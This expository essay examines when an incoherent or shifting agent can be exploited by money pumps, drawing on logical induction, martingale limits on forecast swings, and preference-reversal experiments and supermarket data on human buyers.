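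MarketMaker then sets each day's prices against the firm. Since the firm can't make $1 in total, none of its traders can make an unlimited amount.

The proof also implies a limit on what each trader can win. If trader number k never stands to lose as much as b dollars, it makes less than 3 × 2^(k + b) dollars from the day the firm takes it on. With b at $1, the limit is $12 for the first trader on the list, about $6.3 million for trader number 20, and about $6.6 trillion for number 40. Actual gains may be far smaller, but "cannot be exploited" here means only that the agent's losses to each trader are finite.

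### What the guarantee covers

In the long run, each price settles down, because a simple trader could profit forever from one that kept swinging. The limiting prices are fully coherent. Theorems are priced at $1 and contradictions at $0, and if two claims can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices.

The agent also picks up patterns before it has proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on later inputs. For each input, one can prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2 only by running the program. For large enough n, a logical inductor prices the nth claim close to $1 by day n, however long the program would take to finish. Otherwise an efficient trader could keep buying underpriced claims and profiting once they were proved.

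An assessor usually wants to know how incoherent the agent is on a particular date, and the guarantee doesn't help with that. On any given day, the agent's credences may be badly incoherent, and an efficient trader may be partway through winning its finite but enormous sum. It is also impossible to calculate a deadline for each theorem by which its price will have come close to $1. A program that could do so could also determine whether any given claim is provable, roughly by running the market past the deadline and checking the price. Logicians have shown that no program can determine provability for every claim in arithmetic.

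The method is also far too slow to use, because it searches for prices by trial and error against an ever-growing list of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it impractical. The useful part for judging real agents is its definition of exploitation, which specifies what the adversary can compute and how much it can risk losing.

### A trader with more computing power

A reader of Demski's essay on radical probabilism objected that a much larger bookie could work out what kind of agent it was dealing with, and then how to exploit it. For example, a trader could exploit a market by betting each day on the claim "the market prices this claim below $0.50 today". The trader should buy if the price is below $0.50, because the claim is then true, and sell otherwise, because it is then false.

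A logical inductor learns to price such claims so close to $0.50 that no efficient trader can tell which side the price is on. But a trader with enough time to run the market's program in advance knows the exact price, so it makes at least $0.50 a share whether the claim is true or false. It can make unlimited gains without learning anything about the outside world, by waiting for the proof to appear each time and then betting again.

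Demski replied that logical induction counts only bookies whose strategies run in polynomial time, the limit on efficient traders described above. The agent has a problem if such a bookie can make arbitrarily large amounts of money, even if the bookie isn't sure of winning. Demski contrasted this with the traditional equal-information rule, which makes little sense once computing power varies, because a bookie may be able to calculate future events and beliefs from what it already knows.

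The reply is a good account of what a limited agent can reasonably be blamed for. But a bookie with more computing power still takes the agent's money, so an assessor has to find out whether anyone with that much computing power is likely to trade with the agent.

The agent can choose which traders to defend against. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method would work just as well with a narrower class, such as traders whose computing time grows only in proportion to n. The resulting agent would run faster but miss patterns that take longer to find. A logical inductor must still do more computing than any of the traders it is protected against, because an efficient trader that could calculate the market's prices in advance could win the bet on the market's own price every day.

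*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) sets a similar standard for decisions. Its agent considers hypotheses that recommend options and predict the reward for choosing them. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the rewards they predict. If one option in each decision guarantees at least a certain payoff, the agent learns to get at least that much. Refusing a swap guarantees that the agent loses nothing, so it should eventually stop losing money to a pump. As with logical induction, though, the guarantee doesn't specify when this will happen.

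### Exploitable by whom

Whether an agent can be exploited therefore depends on both the agent and the class of adversaries it faces. In *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, Svozil (2026) shows how to construct, for any trading program that always returns an exact position, a series of prices on which every position it takes loses money. Suppose the program buys one share, then sells one share short to bet on a fall, then holds nothing. The price starts at $100 and moves 10% a day against any position the program holds, to $90, $99 and $108.90. The program loses $10, then $9, then nothing.

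The advantage can also go to the trader. If a known program generates prices that move every day, some trader can calculate each move in advance and profit from it. The two results are compatible because each side wins only when it knows the other's program and can respond to it, and both sides can't do that in the same market.

An exploiter that has to predict the agent from its past behaviour is in a weaker position. Svozil notes that for every program that forecasts whether an agent will buy or sell next, there is a rule of buying and selling that the program gets wrong every time, so no method of prediction works against every agent. But another program may predict that same rule easily, so an agent gains little from being unpredictable to one adversary if others are watching.

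An assessor who says whether an agent is exploitable therefore has to specify what the adversary knows, how many questions it can afford, how much it can compute and how many copies of the agent it will meet. Any of these can change while the agent stays the same. For example, the exploiter that checks every pair of noisy preferences needs 875 identical agents to break even when a question costs one cent, but only nine when it costs a hundredth of a cent.

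## Assess shifting incoherence

An exploiter that has paid to find an inconsistency can still lose money if the inconsistency shifts before the exploiter completes its trades. How much this protects the agent depends on how the inconsistency shifts. The agent may make one unforeseeable change, swing between the same two positions for years, or keep drifting to new positions faster than anyone can learn them.

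### One change of mind

An exploiter can't plan for a single unforeseeable change, and under radical probabilism such a change isn't a fault. But it only disrupts trades that depend on a plan. Suppose an agent has paid $1 to go from A to C and $1 to go from C to B when its preference cycle reverses. An exploiter following a fixed sequence of offers offers A next, and the agent refuses. A shopkeeper who always offers every swap for $1 sells it C and then A, so the agent is back at A after paying $4 instead of $3.

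One large change is also weak evidence of incoherence unless we know how much news to expect. *Election Predictions as Martingales* (2017) treats a forecaster's probability as a price at which others could trade, and criticises forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election that jumped from 48% to 15% while citing uncertainty. It argues that the less anyone knows about the final vote, the less the forecast should move. That is a fair objection to a forecaster who keeps making large jumps, but a coherent forecaster who starts at 48% can have up to a 61% chance of falling to 15% or lower at some point.

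### Buying low and selling high

Suppose the regulator takes years to decide on Vera's drug, and her credence in approval keeps swinging between 0.40 and 0.60. When it is at 0.40, the bookie pays her $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if the regulator approves the drug. When it returns to 0.60, he sells the ticket back to her for $0.60. He gains $0.20 per swing, or $2 after ten, without forecasting when the next swing will come. *Radical Probabilism* describes a version in which the bookie bets when the agent's belief is low and charges a small fee to cancel the bet when it is high.

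Knowing the timing might not help the bookie much. *Trading Prophets with Initial Capital* (2025) analyses a trader who buys below one threshold and sells above another, with transaction costs. If each price is drawn independently from the same distribution, this trader earns on average at least half as much as one who knows every price in advance. But the trader must know the distribution to set the thresholds, much as the bookie must know the range of Vera's swings.

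The bookie risks buying a ticket and never seeing another upward swing. If he buys at $0.40, Vera's credence stays low and the regulator rejects the drug, he loses $0.40, which is the profit from two swings. Any ticket he is left with will be worthless, because if the regulator approved the drug, Vera's credence would pass 0.60 on its way to 1 and give him a chance to sell. He therefore breaks even only if two purchases in three are followed by a rise to 0.60.

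### How often a coherent forecaster should swing

A coherent forecaster's credence can also rise from 0.40 to 0.60 more than once as news comes in. Joseph Doob found a limit on the expected number of these rises, and Roch's *Lecture 5* (2012) proves it using the bookie's trades. The bookie gains at least $0.20 on each completed rise and loses at most $0.40 on a last purchase that he can't resell. If the forecaster is coherent and the bookie knows nothing the forecaster doesn't, the forecaster expects him to make no profit. So $0.20 times the expected number of rises can't exceed $0.40, and the forecaster expects at most 0.4/(0.6 − 0.4) = 2 rises, whatever its starting credence and however long it keeps forecasting.

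The real limit is lower because a probability can't go above 1, which restricts the falls as well as the rises. The mathematician Lester Dubins had found the exact limits for quantities with both a floor and a ceiling, and *On Upcrossing Probabilities* derives them. A coherent forecaster at 0.40 has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 0.60, and at 0.60 it has at most a two-thirds chance of ever falling back to 0.40. Multiplying these chances gives the middle column below, and the expected number of rises is at most 1.2.

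| Rises from 0.40 to 0.60 | Highest chance of at least this many, if the forecaster is coherent | What the bookie's $1 has become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | $1.50 |
| 2 | 30% | $3.38 |
| 3 | 13% | $7.59 |
| 5 | 2.6% | $38 |
| 10 | 0.05% | $2,217 |

In the last column, the bookie starts with $1 and reinvests everything, so he can never lose more than that first dollar. He buys tickets on approval at $0.40 and sells them at $0.60, which turns $1 into $1.50. While Vera's credence is 0.60, a ticket against approval costs $0.40, so he buys those and sells them when her credence falls again.

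Each chance in the table is 1 divided by the bookie's final sum, so the more money he makes, the stronger the evidence that the forecaster has a defect. *Optional Stopping for Superhedging Supermartingales* (Bender and Ferrando, 2026) derives Dubins' limit using only the cost of guaranteeing a payout by trading, without assuming any probabilities.

A coherent agent can keep changing its mind forever if the changes shrink fast enough. In *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, Leike and Hutter (2014) construct fair prices that keep oscillating in this way. For example, their result allows a price that starts at $1 and has at least a 90% chance of swinging around $1 forever, while a trader who caught every swing would make at most $0.10 in total. Otherwise, the price may fall and not recover, and the trader can lose nearly $1.

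### Swings in real forecasts

*Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013) applies the same reasoning to the race for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination. Commentators thought that an unusual number of candidates had risen and then fallen. On the prediction market Intrade, each candidate's contract paid 100 if they won and nothing otherwise. If the prices behaved like coherent probabilities, there should be about (100 − 20)/(20 − 10) = 8 falls from 20 to 10 on average, across all the candidates. There were seven, two each for Sarah Palin, Tim Pawlenty and Newt Gingrich, and one for Rick Perry.

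Aldous points out that no such limit applies to opinion polls, which measure how people would vote tomorrow. Preferences can change as often as fashions in music do. An assessor can therefore count swings to test an agent's beliefs, but not to test its preferences.

*Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) tested the win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes during games. Even with perfect forecasts, the team that eventually loses can reach a 90% chance of winning in up to about one game in nine, unless one team starts as an overwhelming favourite. ESPN's forecasts for 1,832 American football games were consistent with this kind of limit. But in 8,261 basketball games, peaks that should have occurred at most 10% of the time occurred 13.1% of the time.

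If ESPN had traded at its basketball forecasts, someone who knew nothing about basketball could have bet against each team the first time its win probability reached about 91%. The bettor would have taken in about $1.03 per game for tickets that paid out $1. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner warn, though, that the excess may come from how the series was produced or published rather than from overreaction.

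Too many swings also don't prove that an agent is incoherent. Doob's limit applies to the number of swings the agent expects under its own probabilities, which may be wrong. *Radical Probabilism* gives the example of an agent that is certain a fair coin is biased, but not which way. Suppose it initially thinks the coin is equally likely to land heads 60% or 40% of the time. Its credence in the 60% hypothesis is 0.60 whenever heads are one ahead and 0.40 whenever tails are one ahead. It expects one rise from 0.40 to 0.60, but a fair coin produces about six in 1,000 tosses and about 20 in 10,000, and the rises continue for as long as the coin is tossed.

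Although the agent follows probability theory perfectly, it has ruled out the truth, and the bookie makes $0.20 from it on each swing. According to the essay, a rational agent should notice that its probability keeps coming back down and stop moving it so far. A defender of ordinary Bayesian updating can reply that the agent is certain it isn't in a world where this happens, but the agent still loses the same amount of money.

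### Beliefs about future beliefs

A coherent agent's present credence must equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This is the martingale property. An agent that expects to be more confident tomorrow is valuing the same bet at two different prices. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains that only the direction of the next change has to be unpredictable. An agent that has seen most of the evidence can foresee that the change will be small.

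Suppose Vera's credence in approval is 0.50 today, but she thinks it is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.80 tomorrow, an average of 0.60. The bookie buys an approval ticket from her for $0.50. He also sells her, for $0.60, a certificate that pays, in dollars, whatever her credence is tomorrow. Tomorrow he sells the ticket back to her for a price equal to her new credence.

| The bookie's trades | Her credence falls to 0.40 | Her credence rises to 0.80 |
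|---|---|---|
| Approval ticket, bought at $0.50 and resold | −$0.10 | +$0.30 |
| Certificate, sold at $0.60 | +$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

The bookie doesn't need to know which way her credence will move, because she forecasts that herself. But he must be able to see her credence tomorrow, and she must be willing to bet on her own future opinions. If she wrongly expects to stay at 0.50, she won't pay $0.60 for the certificate. He can then make only the first trade, which earns him $0.10 on average if his own forecast of her is right and loses him $0.10 when she turns gloomy.

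One way to look for such drift is to record many beliefs and see whether they predict later changes. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to the changes as a function of the earlier credence, and its slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, so an exploiter can buy what the agent already favours and resell it later. A negative slope means that the agent tends to return to the middle, as Vera does. Errors in measuring the agent's credences can also produce a negative slope, because a reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one.

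Another test, from *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), compares how much an agent's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence, and the uncertainty of a credence p is p × (1 − p). For a coherent agent, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. A credence of 0.40 has an uncertainty of 0.24, and a swing of 0.20 adds 0.04 of movement. Three rises and three falls of that size add up to 0.24, which is all the movement a coherent forecaster at 0.40 expects before the question is settled.

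### The race between learning and drift

Preferences can also move on without ever coming back. Suppose an agent's preference cycle lasts T rounds before another replaces it, and an exploiter needs m rounds to learn each cycle. The exploiter profits only if

(T − m) × takings per round > cost of learning

In the three-item pump, the exploiter takes $3 a round. Suppose learning the cycle takes five rounds and costs $10. If the cycle lasts 20 rounds, the exploiter takes $45 in the remaining 15, for a net gain of $35. If it lasts six rounds, the exploiter takes only $3, for a net loss of $7. The exploiter profits only if the cycle lasts at least nine rounds.

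The exploiter usually can't predict when the cycle will end, so it may also be left with an open position. If that costs $6 on average, the cycle has to last at least 11 rounds to be worth learning.

A random lifetime sometimes helps the exploiter. If a cycle always lasts exactly five rounds, it is gone by the time the exploiter has learned it. If the cycle instead has a one in five chance of changing after each round, it still lasts five rounds on average, but about a third of cycles outlast the learning period, and those continue for another five rounds on average. The exploiter can then expect to take about $4.90 per attempt, which would cover a learning cost of $4 but not $10.

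An exploiter can also learn faster if the agent has copies that drift together. With 10,000 copies, it can ask all its questions in a single round, each to a different copy. This doesn't work if the copies drift separately, because one copy's preferences are then no guide to the others'.

### When the drift has a pattern

An exploiter that learns each cycle too slowly to profit may still come out ahead if it can learn how the preferences change. Suppose the agent whose cycles last six rounds repeats the same four cycles in a fixed order. The exploiter loses $7 on each cycle the first time through, for a total of $28. After that it can predict each cycle and gain $18 from it, so it is ahead after two more cycles.

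If the four cycles come back in random order, the exploiter has to work out which one it is facing. If that takes one round and costs $2, it still makes $13 each time. Only an agent that keeps moving to cycles it has never had before is safe. The agent's safety therefore depends on how long the pattern lasts compared with how long it takes to learn, and an assessor who measures only how long each preference lasts will overestimate that safety.

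*Radical Probabilism* gives an example of a simple pattern that could permanently defeat an agent. A coin lands heads five times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. An agent that uses the share of heads so far as its estimate will swing between about 17% and 83% forever. A bookie who has watched the same tosses and spotted the pattern can win every bet.

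### Randomising on purpose

An agent might try to avoid being exploited by having no patterns. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in secret. One wins $1 from the other if the choices match and loses $1 if they don't. A player who chooses heads 60% of the time loses an average of $0.20 a round to an opponent who has noticed. A player who flips a fair coin breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who knows about the coin, as long as the opponent can't see how it landed. In rock-paper-scissors, the equivalent is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

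Flipping a coin also gives up any chance of winning on average. Against an opponent who plays heads 70% of the time, a player who noticed the bias could make an average of $0.40 a round, while a coin-flipper would average zero.

Randomising does more harm when one option is better than the other. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two warehouses each night, and a thief can steal $300 from the first or $100 from the second if the one he tries is unguarded. If the guard always watches the first, a thief who knows this steals $100 a night from the second. If the guard picks at random and watches the first on three nights out of four, the thief steals an average of $75 a night whichever he tries. But if the thief always tries the first warehouse without checking on the guard, randomising loses an average of $75 a night, while always watching the first would lose nothing.

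Randomising is a waste when nobody is trying to outguess the agent. An agent that flips a coin between an option worth $10 and one worth $8 gives up $1 on average each time.

Randomising also doesn't stop an exploiter who charges for every change of mind, as the dealer did with the stamp collector's fluctuating valuations. Suppose an agent flips a coin each morning to decide whether to hold A or B, and a broker charges $1 a swap. The agent swaps on about half of mornings and pays about $180 a year, even though the broker can't predict any of the swaps. An agent that strictly alternated between A and B would be perfectly predictable and pay twice as much, while one that always kept A would be just as predictable and pay nothing.

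An agent may face both kinds of adversary at once. Suppose it plays matching pennies once a day for $1 against an opponent who watches its habits, and pays a broker $1 whenever it changes sides. Over 30 days, flipping a coin to choose sides costs it about $15 in fees, while never changing sides costs it $30 in lost games. If the stake is only $0.25, flipping still costs about $15, but never changing costs $7.50. In this game, randomising costs less than never changing only if the stake is more than half the fee.

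## Compare the judgement with experiments on people

An exploiter who knows nothing about a particular person may still know how people tend to be inconsistent. The best-documented case is preference reversal, in which people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Experimenters have built money pumps around this pattern, some of which took real money, and observed what people did afterwards.

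Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted the pattern before they tested for it. In earlier work they had noticed that people chose between bets mostly by the chance of winning, but priced a bet mostly by the amount they could win. Several experiments used the same pair of bets. The safer "P bet" (for probability) gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. The riskier "$ bet" gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average.

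| Experiment in 1971 | Chose the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary payoffs, selling prices | 42.5% of choices | 3.1% |
| Imaginary payoffs, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Real payoffs, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. An exploiter sells them the $ bet for $6, swaps it for the P bet, which they prefer, and buys the P bet back for $4. They now hold neither bet, as at the start, but are $2 poorer.

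The exploiter can guess the direction of a reversal without having met the person, since 87% of the reversals in the experiment with real payoffs went the usual way. But 63% of the answers contained no reversal, and in those cases the same trades can lose money. If someone chooses the P bet and prices it $1 above the $ bet, for example, the exploiter loses $1. So the exploiter still has to see the person's own choices and prices before it trades.

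Braga's (2003) review of this research, *Preference Reversal*, describes how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding and replicated it instead. There is still some dispute about how much of the effect is noise. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined the existing data and found that when people have a real incentive to reveal their preferences, stable preferences plus random error explain their answers. If so, an exploiter who has seen one reversal can't be sure of seeing the same one again.

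### A pump in an interview

At least one participant's reversal was stable. He was a college student whom Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed after an experiment. The bets were the same pair, with points instead of cents. He had chosen the safer bet three times, but had priced the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550 points and the safer one at 400 each time.

Lichtenstein knew the participant's answers from the experiment and read them back to him, so he knew everything she knew. After failing to persuade him that the pattern in his answers was irrational, she proposed a money pump game. In the transcript Lichtenstein and Slovic published, she sells him the riskier bet for his price of 550 points, then swaps it for the safer one. After the swap, he remarks that he is losing money. She then buys the safer bet from him for 401 points, leaving her 149 points ahead.

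He saw the point at once and asked how many times they were going to go through this. He also agreed that he might have to change something. He could have escaped the pump by lowering his price for the riskier bet to 399, but he objected that this wasn't what the bet was worth to him, and he couldn't honestly say he would be happier playing it than the safer one. The interview ended with all three answers unchanged.

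Like the shopkeeper's customer with a memory, the student keeps his cyclic preferences but won't repeat the cycle of trades. His objection to the price of 399 also makes sense. If he really valued the riskier bet at 550 points, quoting 399 would let anyone buy it for 151 points less than it was worth to him, slightly more than he lost in the pump.

### Pumps that took real money

Chu and Chu (1990) ran a money pump on people, using real money, in an experiment that Braga describes. They showed each of 83 people a pair of bets and asked which they preferred and what a fair price for each would be. The participants knew they would have to make any trade their answers implied. If the answers conflicted, the experimenters put them through one cycle of trades that lost them money and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers agreed. They did this for three pairs of bets.

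The exploiter in this experiment had complete and current information, because the victims had just supplied it and were bound by it. Those who reversed on the first pair went through the cycle an average of 1.7 times before they stopped.

| People who reversed | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already pumped on an earlier pair | – | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |
| Not yet pumped | 29 of 83 | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |

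The lesson seems to have lasted, since 29 people reversed on the first pair and none of them did so on the third. Knowing the rules was not enough to teach it, because some people who had not yet been pumped reversed later. But the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the 29 may have reversed by chance and would have done better on the next pair anyway. Also, if the seven reversals on the third pair had fallen at random among the 83 people, the pumped group would have had one or none of them about 7% of the time.

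An earlier experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), which Braga also reviews, had the control group that this one lacked. Participants priced and chose between six pairs of bets twice. The experimenters took one group through the money pump once for each reversal and did not pump the other group.

| Per person | Not pumped, first run | Not pumped, second run | Pumped, first run | Pumped, second run |
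|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 1.89 | 1.68 | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Average gap between the two prices | $4.79 | $3.41 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Loss from one round per reversal | $9.05 | $5.73 | $7.91 | $2.83 |

The last row is the product of the other two. For the group that didn't go through the pump, it shows what they would have lost. Exposure fell by 64% among people who had been through the pump and by 37% among people who hadn't, so more than half of the pumped group's improvement may have come from practice. That group was also still exposed after one lesson, whereas Chu and Chu kept going until each person's answers agreed.

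Learning this fast makes people poor targets for an exploiter who has to search for their inconsistencies. The search for a hidden cycle in 100 items looked profitable when each agent with a cycle paid $3 a round for ten rounds. If each pays for only 1.7 rounds, an exploiter who has to ask about all 4,950 pairs at one cent each needs 20 identical agents to break even, instead of four. Exploiting preference reversal doesn't require this search, because the exploiter already knows where to look.

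### What the victims learned

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether people apply what they learn from market-like discipline to decisions that nobody can exploit. After exposing people's choices to that discipline, they looked at how the same people handled hypothetical bets, including bets on environmental outcomes such as seeing a grizzly bear. People stopped reversing their preferences there too, by lowering the values they put on bets.

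A real loss may not be necessary. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a follow-up by Cherry and Shogren in which made-up examples of money pumps had much the same effect as real ones. Both kinds also lowered the prices people later put on long shots outside any preference reversal task.

That last result makes it doubtful that people had learned to be consistent in general, because a habit of checking answers against each other would not by itself lower the price of a bet that didn't conflict with any other answer. Every one of these tasks contains a long shot that people tend to price too high, so someone who has learned only to quote less for long shots will pass them all. None of these experiments tested whether people who had stopped reversing were also less likely to have preference cycles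 of the kind Tversky found, or credences that don't add up. An assessor can count on the correction extending to other long shots, but has no evidence that it extends beyond them.

The participants in Chu and Chu's experiment had even less reason to examine their preferences. They never played the bets, so it only mattered whether their answers agreed, and they could make them agree by changing a number.

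Still, lowering the price is probably the right correction for most people, even if it wasn't for the student. In another study that Braga reviews, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) looked at 620 reversals in which a fixed sum of cash lay between the person's prices for the two bets. Each person had also chosen between the cash and each bet. In 84% of the reversals, the person took the cash over the $ bet, although they had priced the bet above that sum. Only 10% were true preference cycles, in which the person chose the $ bet over the cash, the cash over the P bet, and the P bet over the $ bet.

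Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, point out that a test with only a few fixed sums of cash can miss cycles that other sums would reveal. They therefore estimated each bet's value to people from many repeated choices between the bet and different sums. Measured this way, preference reversals largely disappeared, and the few that remained were small. When the same people named prices directly, the reversals returned in full. The inconsistency is mostly between choosing and pricing, so an exploiter needs a setting in which people must trade at the prices they name.

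### Errors that a market punishes

People rarely face their own inconsistencies as directly in ordinary markets as they do in a money pump. Loomes and colleagues asked whether repeated trading removes preference reversal without a pump. They started from an account of how markets could correct people, which they call market discipline. On this account, people correct an error only after it has cost them something, and many errors cost nothing.

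Suppose a bet is worth £4 to a bidder in an auction where everyone who bids more than the market price buys at that price.

| Bid | Market price | Result | Does the error cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6 | £5 | Pays £5 for something worth £4 | Yes, £1 |
| £4.50 | £5 | Doesn't buy | No |
| £6 | £3 | Buys and gains £1, as an accurate bid would | No |
| £3.50 | £3 | Buys and gains £1, as an accurate bid would | No |
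| £2 | £3 | Misses a gain of £1 | Yes, £1 |

A trader's error is costly only if the price falls between their bid and the true value. So with repetition, the traders whose bids set the price should become accurate, while others can stay wrong indefinitely. An assessor can learn little from a market price that looks consistent about any trader whose bid isn't close to it.

Loomes and colleagues tested this with 175 students in 33 groups of five or seven. The $ bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the P bet an 81% chance of £4. Each group bought and sold each bet in separate auctions of six rounds, with the median bid or asking price as the market price. After every round, participants learned the price and whether they had traded. At the end they chose between the two bets. Nobody compared their prices with their choices or traded against the difference.

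Market discipline reduced one anomaly, people's tendency to demand more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. For the $ bet, this gap averaged £1.46 in the first round and £0.53 in the last. Among the median traders, who set the price, it fell from £1.65 to £0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Preference reversal hardly changed.

| Of 175 people | Usual reversals, round 1 | Usual reversals, round 6 | Opposite reversals, round 1 | Opposite reversals, round 6 |
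|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Buying prices | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

It also persisted among the people whom the market should have corrected best. In the last round of the selling auctions, 58 people had asking prices close to the market price for both bets. Of these, 17 reversed in the usual direction and five in the opposite one. Results for whole groups were less clear. The number of groups whose market prices conflicted in the usual way with the majority's choice fell from ten to three for selling prices but rose from five to eight for buying prices, and 33 groups are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

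The auctions could not have shown people this inconsistency, because people only priced the bets and never chose between them. Someone who asks £5 for the $ bet finds out whether it sold, but not that they would rather have the P bet. Loomes and colleagues add that people may have no true value for a bet until someone asks them for a price. If so, the market cannot steer them back to one.

An unexploited reversal also costs very little. Harrison (1994) calculated that inconsistent answers in one earlier experiment cost participants about 0.64 cents per decision, because a wrong price often makes no difference to the outcome and each decision had only a 1 in 18 chance of counting. Braga objects that nobody can observe the full cost and that it may be several times higher. Even then, it would be far less than the $3.27 that each reversal cost people on their first run through the pump in Berg,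 Dickhaut and O'Brien's experiment.

Other market experiments had looked more encouraging. *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1993) reports second-price auctions in which the lowest asker sold the bet at the second-lowest asking price. Among people who chose the P bet, the share who priced the $ bet higher fell from 75% to 28% by the fifth round. But participants tended to move their asking prices towards the last market price, which in this kind of auction is always near the bottom of the range. Prices for the $ bet are more spread out, so they had further to fall. Loomes and colleagues used the median price to avoid this bias.

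Another explanation, which Braga suggests, is that most participants in these auctions went on to play the bets, and losing on the $ bet taught them what it was worth. Kim and Hoffman (2018) found that watching bets played out beforehand also reduces the usual reversals, without any pumping. An agent that has become more consistent with experience may have learned about the goods or copied a price, and neither means it will notice the next conflict between its answers.

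### Traders who can refuse

Chu and Chu's participants had to buy and sell at the same "fair" price. People who are free to refuse will buy only at a price they are willing to pay and sell only at a price they are willing to accept. The gap between these two prices protects them, and we can estimate how much from Loomes and colleagues' figures.

| Average prices of all 175 people | Round 1 | Round 6 |
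|---|---|---|
| Asking price for the $ bet | £5.39 | £4.14 |
| Buying price for the $ bet | £3.93 | £3.61 |
| Asking price for the P bet | £3.49 | £3.15 |
| Taken by a pump that holds people to their asking prices | £1.90 | £0.99 |
| Taken by a pump that people enter freely | £0.44 | £0.46 |

The exploiter sells the $ bet and later buys the P bet back. If it can hold people to their asking prices for both, it takes £1.90 a round at first and about half as much after six rounds of market experience. If people are free to refuse, it has to sell the $ bet at their buying price and gets only £0.44, but experience doesn't reduce that amount. The estimate is rough because the averages include the 99 people who chose the $ bet and would have refused to swap it for the P bet.

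Outside the laboratory, a person can also stop dealing with the exploiter. Loomes and colleagues say that transparent money pumps usually occur only in confidence tricks, and that people protect themselves with simple rules, like ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail. These rules work equally well for people with incoherent preferences, but they don't prevent losses on deals people seek out themselves, as Taiwan's individual investors did.

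Ordinary trade also differs from the experiments in its timing. Lichtenstein's student bought, swapped and sold within a few minutes, all with the same person, and noticed the loss before the round was over. A buyer who overpays one firm in March and sells too cheaply to another in June never compares the two trades. The buyer therefore learns more slowly, but no single exploiter collects the whole loss.

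People seem to be more consistent when the goods are familiar and the stakes are real. In a 1994 study that Braga reviews, Peter Bohm asked finance students and bank employees to compare 1,000 Swedish kronor payable in three months with 1,200 payable in 15 months. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment priced the later one higher. In a group of 32 students bidding for real payments, only 15% did, and reversals in the opposite direction were about as common. *The Market* (List and Millimet, 2004) likewise reports considerable evidence that market experience makes individuals more rational. But Loomes and colleagues cite a 2002 study by List in which professional sports-card dealers showed a "more is less" error, so experience in a trade doesn't remove every inconsistency within it.

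### Money pumps in supermarket records

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) used panel data on food spending to measure how inconsistent households' purchases were. They calculated how much money someone could have extracted from the households. Their money pump index compares what a household paid for each basket with what another basket it bought would have cost at the same prices.

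In Lanier and colleagues' example, a consumer spent $5 in each of two weeks when the other week's basket would have cost $4, so the pump takes $2 out of $10. In a longer cycle, the calculation compares each basket with the next, and the last with the first. Lanier and colleagues explain that their own measure gives a higher figure than Echenique and colleagues' because it finds the most a trader could have taken over the whole record, instead of averaging the takings over the possible cycles.

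Echenique and colleagues found many violations of the consistency rules, but the amounts an adversary could extract were mostly small. Once they allowed for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. In a 2010 version of the work, they wrote that most households deviate from rationality but come close to it. Counting violations alone would have made these households look far more exploitable than they were.

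Even these small sums are what a trader could earn with hindsight. In the two-week example, she sells the consumer one unit of the first good and two of the second for $5, and buys two of the first and one of the second for $4. She is now $1 ahead, with one unit too many of the first good and one too few of the second. The following week's prices and purchases would let her reverse this and earn another $1. If the second good instead rises from $2 to $3 while the first stays at $1, she pays $3 for the missing unit, gets only $1 for the spare one, and ends up $1 behind.

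Echenique and colleagues calculate the index from a finished record, which already shows how every such position turned out. They use the pump only as a unit of measurement and take no stand on whether anyone really exploits consumers this way.

The trader in Lanier and colleagues' paper knows only how often each price and each basket occurs. This trader doesn't need hindsight, but only if those frequencies stay the same for long enough. The paper also describes shoppers who go by out-of-date prices, which would make their mistakes easier to predict. A trader who knew that a household was always a week behind could use this week's prices to work out what it would buy next week.

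A household with a high index last year may lose nothing this year, because guests, an illness or a new job can produce a cycle that never recurs. Bouacida studied choices recorded in laboratories and by supermarket scanners, and found that most people's choices leave little ambiguity about which option in each set is best for them. That finding doesn't show whether an exploiter could count on last year's cycle happening again.

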